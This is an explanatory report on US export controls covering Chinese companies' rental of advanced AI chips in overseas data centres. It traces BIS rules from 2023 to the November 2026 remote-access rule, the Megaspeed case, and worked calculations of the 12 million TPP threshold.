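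BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if nobody had broken the EAR. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *Rescind and Replace* (2025) that this threatens parties that lack the knowledge required for a formal violation. Crowell & Moring, in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, compares it to a "secondary sanction", a penalty that one country imposes on foreigners for dealings outside its jurisdiction. A listing could end the supply of new chips to a data centre that depends on American ones.

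A companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs for suppliers. Some describe a likely front company, such as a large buyer with a residential address or almost no presence online. Another is a buyer who won't disclose where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Two concern data centres directly:

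- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered.
- An infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provider cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

A shortage of electricity at a data centre is a sign of smuggling because it suggests that the chips may be going somewhere else. A Chinese user, however, may be a lawful tenant, so BIS was asking suppliers to treat as suspicious a business that the EAR generally permitted. It also suggested that suppliers get IaaS customers to state in writing that they were not providing chips for training on behalf of companies from D:5 countries or Macau. An operator with an ordinary Chinese tenant could not honestly sign this, even though the licence requirement applied only if the supplier knew of a weapons or military intelligence use.

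A supplier that sees a warning sign must make enquiries, and can go ahead with the sale if the answers are satisfactory. Several of the signs would apply to honest newcomers. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is probably true of Datasection, the Japanese company that entered AI infrastructure only in 2024.

BIS also advised suppliers to look harder at data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of such servers. At about 120 kilowatts for each 72-chip Blackwell rack, that is enough for

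10,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 83 racks,

or about 6,000 chips, before cooling. INF Tech's 32 racks would need less than 4 megawatts and could fall below the threshold. ByteDance's planned 500 racks would need six times the threshold.

### Why Chinese companies could rent chips but not own them

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended on where a chip was going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy the servers that its parent could not buy in Shenzhen, install them in Singapore and let the parent's engineers log in, without involving an independent cloud operator.

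BIS stopped this on 17 November 2023 by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company they knew had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applied wherever the company itself was located outside the United States. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says the purpose was to prevent companies from setting up servers in other countries that would let Chinese firms continue to train AI models.

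The new requirement achieved that purpose only when the Chinese firm owned the servers. In 2024, two companies in Johor, one with a Chinese parent and the other with Malaysian owners, might both have wanted H100 servers to train models for the same company in Shenzhen. The Chinese subsidiary would have needed a licence, and BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. The Malaysian-owned company would have needed no licence, and could have rented its servers to the Chinese subsidiary, or directly to the Shenzhen company, on the day they arrived.

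Owning chips would often suit a large Chinese company better than renting them. Datasection's customer for the Osaka cluster agreed to pay $406 million over three years to use chips that cost $272 million, and would own nothing at the end. Part of the difference pays for electricity, staff and the building, which an owner must also pay for, but an owner could keep using the chips for several more years. The licence requirement took away the option of buying. The INF Tech, Datasection and ByteDance deals all came after November 2023, which fits a switch from owning to renting but doesn't prove it, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in those years and companies that could lawfully buy them rented them too.

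The licence requirement also gave Chinese firms a reason to support operators they did not own. A tenant could sign a long contract before the operator bought any chips, or help it raise the money for them. The more of the cost and risk the tenant took on, the more the arrangement would look like ownership, but the requirement depended on where the operator and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

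### The guidance of May 2026

For a year, some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In January 2025 BIS had moved it to a different section of the EAR as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The question mattered most in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where sales to companies without a Chinese parent had needed no licence before the rule.

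BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the licence requirement had applied all along. The requirement covers every destination outside the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on 17 June, added that it covers servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

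Suppliers had evidently asked because some had sold, or wanted to sell, to Chinese subsidiaries. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* notes that BIS referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that it expects them to review past sales. BIS was more lenient with data centres that already had the chips, telling "bona fide operators" that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing the chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as including data centres that received chips without the necessary licence. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator.

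When BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence to own an H200 in Shenzhen than in Johor. But in Johor it could rent an H200, or a more powerful Blackwell chip, without a licence.

### The Megaspeed case

Lawful rental can be hard to tell from diversion, as the case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International. It rents out computing power for training AI models and was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026).

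Both the value and the nature of the trade are in dispute. A banner on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* promotes another of the outlet's articles, which alleges that ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, enabled more than $7 billion of "Nvidia Chip Sales to China". The phrase could mean that chips went to China or that Chinese customers used them elsewhere. Before November 2026 the law treated the two differently. Megaspeed needed no licence if it was independent of any Chinese parent, kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies for commercial work. It broke the law if it sent them to China without a licence. If its ultimate parent had been Chinese, it would also have needed licences to buy the chips.

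US investigators suspect diversion, and the Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments made parts of their inquiry public on 16 November 2026. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's police had found no offence, but had warned Huang, barred her from returning to the country and continued to investigate.

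On 23 November BIS moved to put six Megaspeed companies on the Entity List, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, which *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* identifies as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Naming them together suggests that BIS sees a connection, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips, or where any user's chips were. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not say that a diversion had occurred. The listing means suppliers need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

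Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). On 12 November the company said it was examining its own chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry, and its directors said they had no grounds to believe that national security or the company's secrets had suffered (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned in November over his relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. Nvidia plans to have its independent directors supervise export controls, and is recruiting a head of compliance who will answer to a committee of the board (GeekRadar, *Nvidia brings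 Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues*, 2026). President Trump, citing the attorney general, said that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but that Nvidia should continue its internal inquiry into export compliance (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026).

Faisal found that Nvidia's public directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in late November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it. Nvidia has yet to explain the listing.

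### Where the line ran in early November 2026

BIS issued its new rule on 16 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. The table applies the rules as they stood before that date. "Licensable" means the transaction needs a licence, which BIS may refuse. "Forbidden" means the conduct breaks the law as stated. The chips are H100s unless the table names another model.

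| Situation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent buys chips for its own data centre | Lawful | BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's wider licence requirement |
| The operator rents them to a Shenzhen company for commercial training | Lawful | The tenant receives computing power and no controlled item |
| An American cloud company rents the same company chips in the United States | Lawful | The same reasoning applies, subject to the limits on US persons |
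| An operator abroad rents chips to a Chinese company on the Entity List | Probably lawful | The list restricts the supply of items, but BIS could dispute who the end user is |
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys chips for use in Singapore | Licensable, presumption of denial | The headquarters requirement of 2023 |
| A company in China buys H200s for use there | Licensable, case-by-case review | The policy of January 2026, if the exporter meets its conditions |
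| A company in China buys Blackwell B300s for use there | Licensable, presumption of denial | The chip is too powerful for the January 2026 policy |
| A supplier sends chips to a data centre, knowing that a Chinese tenant will train a model there for military intelligence | Licensable | End-use controls, as BIS explained in May 2025 |
| An American engineer abroad helps a tenant to train a model, knowing that it is for missile design in China | Licensable | The limits on US persons |
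| An operator ships its servers to Shenzhen without a licence | Forbidden | Unlicensed reexport |
| A supplier sells chips without a licence to a buyer that it knows is a front for a Chinese parent | Forbidden | The supplier knows that the headquarters requirement applies |

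## How did US regulators try to close the channel before November 2026?

US officials began looking for a way to control rentals in October 2023, three years before they issued a rule to do it. They could restrict the chips, restrict the rental service, or make cloud operators find out who their customers were. Their choice depended partly on what the law allowed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, lets BIS license the movement of a chip and attach conditions to the licence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate dealings with foreigners, including services, but only to address that emergency.

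### The questions of October 2023

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that stopped Chinese subsidiaries abroad from buying chips freely. At the end of the rule, BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to ask the public what further regulations it might need for customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested thresholds based on the number of weights, the computing used in training or the amount of training data. It also asked cloud operators whether they could tell when a customer was developing such a model. Comments were due by 18 December 2023.

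In the same list of questions, BIS invited designs for chips that nobody could join into a large cluster. In its example, a group of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. The 2022 controls had applied to chips that could exchange 600 gigabytes per second. Anyone could use a chip with the 1-gigabyte limit, owned or rented, to train small and medium models, so BIS could exempt it from the controls. BIS also asked how easily suppliers could find out where a buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered.

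Nobody had to do anything except, if they wished, reply. The next proposal came three months later and used a different legal power.

### The proposal to identify customers

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report some of the models those customers trained. The text is available as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Before opening an account, a company would have had to collect the customer's name, address and source of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also have needed the name of anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of the American company's service would have had to make the same checks.

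The cloud company would also have had 15 days to tell Commerce after finding out that a foreign customer's deal could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, the dates of the training, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. Commerce left the definition of a large model to later rules. A civil penalty could have reached twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful offender could have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

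None of this would have stopped an ordinary rental. If the Shenzhen company had rented H100s from an American cloud company, Commerce would have learned its name and the size of its training run, but the run would have continued. The Secretary of Commerce could have banned accounts for particular foreigners or countries, but only if there were reasonable grounds to connect them to malicious cyber activity.

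The proposal would have done even less in Southeast Asia, because it applied to US persons, which included the foreign branches of American companies but not independent foreign operators. Indosat, Datasection and Aolani would have had no duties under it unless they were reselling an American company's service. A Chinese customer that did not want to answer an American company's questions could have rented from one of them instead.

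The proposal had these limits because of the legal power Commerce was using. Arnold & Porter (2024) trace the identity checks to an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, and the duties concerning resellers and training to one that President Biden signed in October 2023. Both orders relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, so the proposal treated AI models as possible hacking tools and was not designed to limit how much computing Chinese companies could use.

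Commerce appears never to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. According to a presidential notice on govinfo, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports, in January 2025. The notice describes the emergency as continuing and mentions no revocation of the 2021 order, so Commerce could still use that order to require identity checks.

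### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have reached the cloud

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to controlling chips, this time worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule and issued under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), required a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips to any country. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text.

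Companies in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom, could have used a standing permission instead, as long as their headquarters and ultimate parents were also in partner countries or the United States. The buyer would have had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside those countries for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. Datasection could have bought its chips for Osaka without an individual licence and rented them to Tencent, but not for training such models.

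For most other countries outside Group D:5, BIS set limits on computing power. It would presume approval of licences until a country reached its limit, then refuse them. The table converts the main limits into H100s by dividing them by 15,800, the TPP of one H100.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
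| One operator with national approval, in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

The country limit applied regardless of who used the chips. If the 36,000 chips that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance had been H100s, they would have taken up 72 per cent of Malaysia's allowance. Blackwell chips score more than twice as high, so the planned cluster of Blackwell chips would have exceeded the allowance. A Malaysian bank that wanted its own large cluster would have drawn on the same allowance, even if it had no dealings with China. BIS could double the allowance for a country whose government gave suitable assurances.

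An operator could avoid the country limit by getting BIS's approval in advance. Companies from the partner countries and the United States could apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres in most of the world. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries and the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's entire allowance for licensed chips. Other operators could apply for national approval, one country at a time, and had to send BIS a list of their customers twice a year.

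BIS attached conditions to both kinds of approval. An operator had to report any Chinese companies that owned a stake in it or held its debt, which would have exposed a Chinese tenant that was secretly paying for the chips. The operator also needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models for companies from outside the United States and the partner countries. The conditions allowed rentals for running finished models, and BIS said it would ban these only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

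### Model weights as an export

The rule also responded to the 2009 reasoning that a tenant receives no controlled item. BIS made the weights of the most advanced models a controlled item in their own right. Even weights produced abroad would come under the EAR if they were trained on controlled chips, because BIS treated the chips as a plant and the weights as the plant's product. A Shenzhen company that trained such a model in Johor would have needed a licence to copy the weights home, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

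The control began at 10²⁶ training operations, which is a great deal of computing. Suppose that a company had 2,300 H100s, roughly the number of chips in INF Tech's cluster, and that each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical 16-bit speed. It would need

10²⁶ ÷ (2,300 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 109 million seconds,

or nearly three and a half years. INF Tech's Blackwell chips are faster but would probably still have needed more than a year. At the slower H100 speed, a cluster of 36,000 chips would get there in about 80 days. So the limits on training would have mattered to ByteDance but hardly to INF Tech or to the engineers with the suitcases.

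BIS also exempted published weights, and any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved. The control would have had little effect on Chinese developers that publish their weights, as many do.

Enforcing the control on model exports would have depended on cloud operators, since BIS cannot see a customer copying a file. BIS therefore added a warning to its guidance that operators should be suspicious if they were helping to train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the partner countries. This covered Indian and Brazilian companies as well as Chinese ones. The operator was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the operator was to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.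 An operator that did neither risked aiding a violation.

The law firm Faegre Drinker says this warning helps cloud companies in the United States that train models for the American subsidiaries of foreign firms, though BIS's wording doesn't limit it to those cases. Another law firm, Milbank, saw the rule as part of a growing push by BIS to control who can use infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

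### Why Commerce dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. AP quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The law firm Steptoe reports another objection, that the rule would have undermined US relations with other countries. According to the National Law Review, companies with data-centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India had a direct interest in the decision, because the rule limited how much computing power they could install there and how they could use it.

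These objections concern rationing chips among friendly countries and have little to do with whether a Chinese company should be able to rent a cluster in Johor, but the limits on rentals were in the same rule and were withdrawn with the rest of it. The National Law Review suggested that officials would probably worry about reopening the IaaS loophole, and described BIS's guidance of the same day as an attempt to cover the gap, though the guidance did not require a licence for ordinary rentals.

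Commerce had announced its decision in a press release, but the rule stayed in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have sent the decision to Congress first. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and was using its discretion over enforcement. GAO's legal opinion, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it concluded that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone and suspended their obligations in practice. GAO therefore found that Commerce had to submit the refusal to Congress before it could take effect.

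GAO cannot compel an agency to act, and BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. The confusion over the older headquarters requirement may have affected chip sales. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before BIS issued guidance on 31 May. Administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

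### The withdrawn replacement

Commerce sent a replacement to other agencies for review in late February 2026. According to the official agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), it would provide "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. But the draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In that respect it resembled the rule Commerce had condemned as burdensome.

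Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving reasons. An official told Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft" (*US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). Commerce also shelved a narrower draft that, because of fears of diversion, would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand. These delays may reflect a lack of capacity as well as disagreement over policy. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS had lost many staff and been through a long government shutdown.

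### The review of August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the newest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies reached Nvidia chips abroad.

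The staff were compiling a list of countries where black markets supplied chips to China, which is normal work for an enforcement office. They were also listing countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, even though this was generally legal. The accusation against Moonshot had conflated black-market supply with remote use, although renting chips from an independent operator in Thailand would probably have been lawful.

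It was still unclear whether BIS had power over cloud deals, and Stanciuc notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to settle the question. A list of host countries would be useful even without the bill, because BIS can require a licence to send chips to a country whether or not it has authority over leases signed there. By late August, officials were drafting new controls on Chinese access to remote servers. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the draft a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" and said that officials might show it to industry as early as September.

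## What does the November 2026 rule require?

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the November rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to a BIS press release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

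The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China, the other D:5 countries or Macau. It also requires a licence to send chips to five countries, no matter who rents the computing. It tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment on it.

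### What triggers the licence requirement

The provision on rentals is a new section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), numbered 744.24. It is an end-use control, so it applies wherever the chips are going. A supplier needs a licence if three things are true:

1. The supplier is exporting, reexporting or transferring an advanced computing item.
2. The supplier knows that the item is for use in a data centre that provides computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
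3. The computing power that those companies get is more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP).

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips and computers classified as 3A090 and 4A090, the related software and technology, and products that the EAR classify mainly for another reason, such as encryption, but that contain equally powerful chips. High-bandwidth memory, a component that sits beside the processor, is exempt when sold separately.

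The supplier's knowledge is assessed as of the time of the transaction and, as elsewhere in the EAR, includes awareness of a high probability. A server maker plainly has this knowledge if it sells 32 racks to a telecoms company after itself finding the Shanghai start-up that will use them. The word "indirectly" covers a tenant that rents through a reseller, as Tencent reportedly did with Datasection's chips.

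The new control applies even if the supplier does not know of any use for weapons or military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance of May 2025 applied only if the supplier had such knowledge. The new control covers ordinary commercial work, and running finished models as well as training them. The Bureau justifies this on the grounds that such computing could support activities including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

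The tenant still does not need a licence. The rule requires one for supplying the chips or changing their use, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. BIS held in 2009 that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it. BIS has in effect returned to its pre-2009 method for computers, which controlled remote use through conditions on the hardware.

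A supplier cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product. Morrison Foerster explain that the *de minimis* rule, which usually exempts products with only a small share of controlled US parts, does not apply. If a Taiwanese company puts eight American chips into its own server and sells it to a data centre in Osaka, the company needs a licence on the same terms as an American exporter, however much of the server's value is Taiwanese.

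### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

A data centre's total is the sum of its chips' TPP. The exact figure for one H100 is 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without passing the threshold. A 758th would bring the total TPP to 12,000,656. The limit is also 757 for the H200, which has the same computing speed and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on sales to China named the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with this calculation.

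Blackwell chips reach the threshold sooner. BIS counts dense operations, which are half the "sparse" figure of 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Nvidia advertises for its GB200 rack of 72 chips. That comes to 5,000 trillion per chip, so each chip has a TPP of 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. The control starts above 12 million, so the limit is 300 chips. Four full racks hold 288, so a data centre can provide four full racks but not five. Using the sparse figure by mistake would give a limit of 150 chips, or two full racks.

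| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Full servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 | 72 servers of 8 |
| Nvidia B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of 8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |

An installation of this size is small by industry standards. Four GB200 racks draw about 480 kilowatts before cooling, while BIS's 2025 guidance advised suppliers to look harder at data centres that could run 10 megawatts, about twenty times as much. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, and Datasection's 5,000 in Osaka come to about 180 million, or fifteen times. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have been 120 times the threshold. The more than 300 H100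 servers that a former Bitcoin miner placed in Australia for a company in Beijing would have been three times the threshold, assuming eight chips in each.

A tenant below the threshold can still do a lot of computation. If 757 H100s each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, they complete about 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is a tenth of the training compute at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

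TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect whether it exceeds the threshold. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though it gets far more computing.

### Linked data centres and a worked example

The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers" to stop operators from staying below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. This could matter a great deal to large cloud companies, whose sites often work together in this way, because Chinese customers might rent only a few dozen chips at each site but pass the threshold across all of them.

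Suppose that an invented operator, Kita Cloud, has Japanese owners and runs 1,000 H100s in Osaka and another 1,000 in Fukuoka.

| Tenant | Site | H100s | TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop with headquarters in Shenzhen | Osaka | 450 | 7.12 million | Yes |
| Japanese bank | Osaka | 550 | 8.71 million | No |
| Tokyo subsidiary of a Beijing robotics company | Fukuoka | 400 | 6.33 million | Yes, because of its ultimate parent |
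| South Korean carmaker | Fukuoka | 600 | 9.50 million | No |

Each site has a total TPP of 15.8 million, but the threshold applies only to the computing that companies from D:5 countries or Macau receive. If the sites operate separately, Osaka provides these companies with 7.12 million and Fukuoka with 6.33 million, so neither passes the threshold. If Kita connects the sites and moves jobs between them, the combined total is 13.46 million and the control applies. Kita would have to take 93 chips away from its Chinese tenants to get back below the threshold.

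This calculation adds the two Chinese tenants' computing power together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies", so the limit might apply to each customer separately, in which case neither tenant would reach it. A cautious operator would still count them together, because the stated aim is to control how much a data centre supplies to such companies.

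Suppose the sites are linked and Kita orders another 200 H100s for the South Korean carmaker, which has nothing to do with China. On a literal reading of the rule, the server maker would still need a licence to deliver them, because the control covers chips for use in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Having Chinese customers can therefore delay chips for every other tenant, which gives operators a reason to keep those customers in separate buildings on separate networks. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider this, and suggest that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up TPP.

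### When the use changes later

The earlier controls had little effect on a chip once it had reached a lawful buyer. In 2024, the Malaysian company in Johor could buy H100s to serve a local bank, lose the bank as a customer, and then rent the chips to a Shenzhen company without a further licence.

Under the new rule, this second step needs a licence if it takes the data centre over the threshold. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must apply for the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if they took no part in the original sale, so a company that buys used servers has the same duty.

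If Kita had run its two sites separately and linked them in December 2026, the linking would have changed the use of its chips, so Kita would have needed a licence even though it had not bought, sold or moved anything.

Under a separate provision, an operator whose data centre was already over the threshold before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days of that date to continue, or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending at BIS would not be enough. The 90-day period applies only to services that began before the rule was published.

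BIS threatens anyone who continues without a licence with "future export restrictions", rather than declaring that they break the law. It may have chosen this indirect threat because an operator that merely continues an old rental makes no new export, reexport or transfer, and those are the events for which BIS can require a licence. The restrictions would presumably stop the operator from buying more American chips. For a company like Datasection, whose business depends on buying them, that may be as effective as a fine.

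### Recommender systems and the review of licences

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. These programs predict which product a customer will buy or which video a user will watch. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on a recommendation system, and to Alibaba, which runs online shops. In the example, if the Shenzhen shop uses its 450 chips in Osaka only to recommend products, Kita's remaining Chinese customer accounts for 6.33 million TPP and the sites can stay linked. But an H100 used to rank products can later be used to train a chatbot, and companies increasingly use the same kinds of model for both tasks. An operator that relies on the exception therefore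 needs a way to know what its tenant is running. Morrison Foerster treats how the exception fits with the 90-day provision as a separate legal question.

BIS will review applications under the new control case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on ownership, since the January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for companies with Chinese parents that want to buy chips in other countries. A Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 B200s in Osaka would therefore probably be refused if it tried to buy them, but a supplier might get a licence if a Japanese operator will own the chips and rent them to the company. The chance may be small, since BIS writes that the restrictions "will undermine" such companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

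Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. This requires more than checking where a customer is headquartered. For example, if a Chinese investor held 30 per cent of a Singapore company, the supplier would have to find that stake and consider who controls the company, even if it had no Chinese parent.

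### The five countries

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It cites the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

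This requirement does not depend on who the tenants are or how much computing they get. If a Malaysian hospital wants one server with eight H100s, its supplier must apply for a licence, even though the server's TPP is about 1 per cent of the threshold for rentals. In the 2024 Johor example, a licence would now be needed at the first step, when the Malaysian company buys the server.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption applies when such a company is the end user or the ultimate consignee (the last party to receive the goods), and the supplier must report the transactions. Stan says these reports are monthly. Under this exemption, Nvidia can supply an American cloud company's data centre in Johor without a licence, but needs one to supply a Malaysian, Japanese or British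 competitor nearby. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies from 18 partner countries qualify for approvals that covered most of the world, but BIS has offered them no equivalent under the November 2026 rule.

The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. If the American company rents more than 12 million TPP in Johor to Chinese customers, its suppliers need a licence under section 744.24 as they would anywhere else.

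| Chips for a data centre in | Owner | Computing for companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Japanese | 700 H100s | No |
| Osaka | Japanese | 800 H100s | Yes, because of the end use |
| Johor | Malaysian | None | Yes, because of the destination |
| Johor | American | 700 H100s | No, but the supplier must report |
| Johor | American | 800 H100s | Yes, because of the end use |
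| Johor or Osaka | Chinese | Any amount | Yes, because of the owner, as since 2023 |

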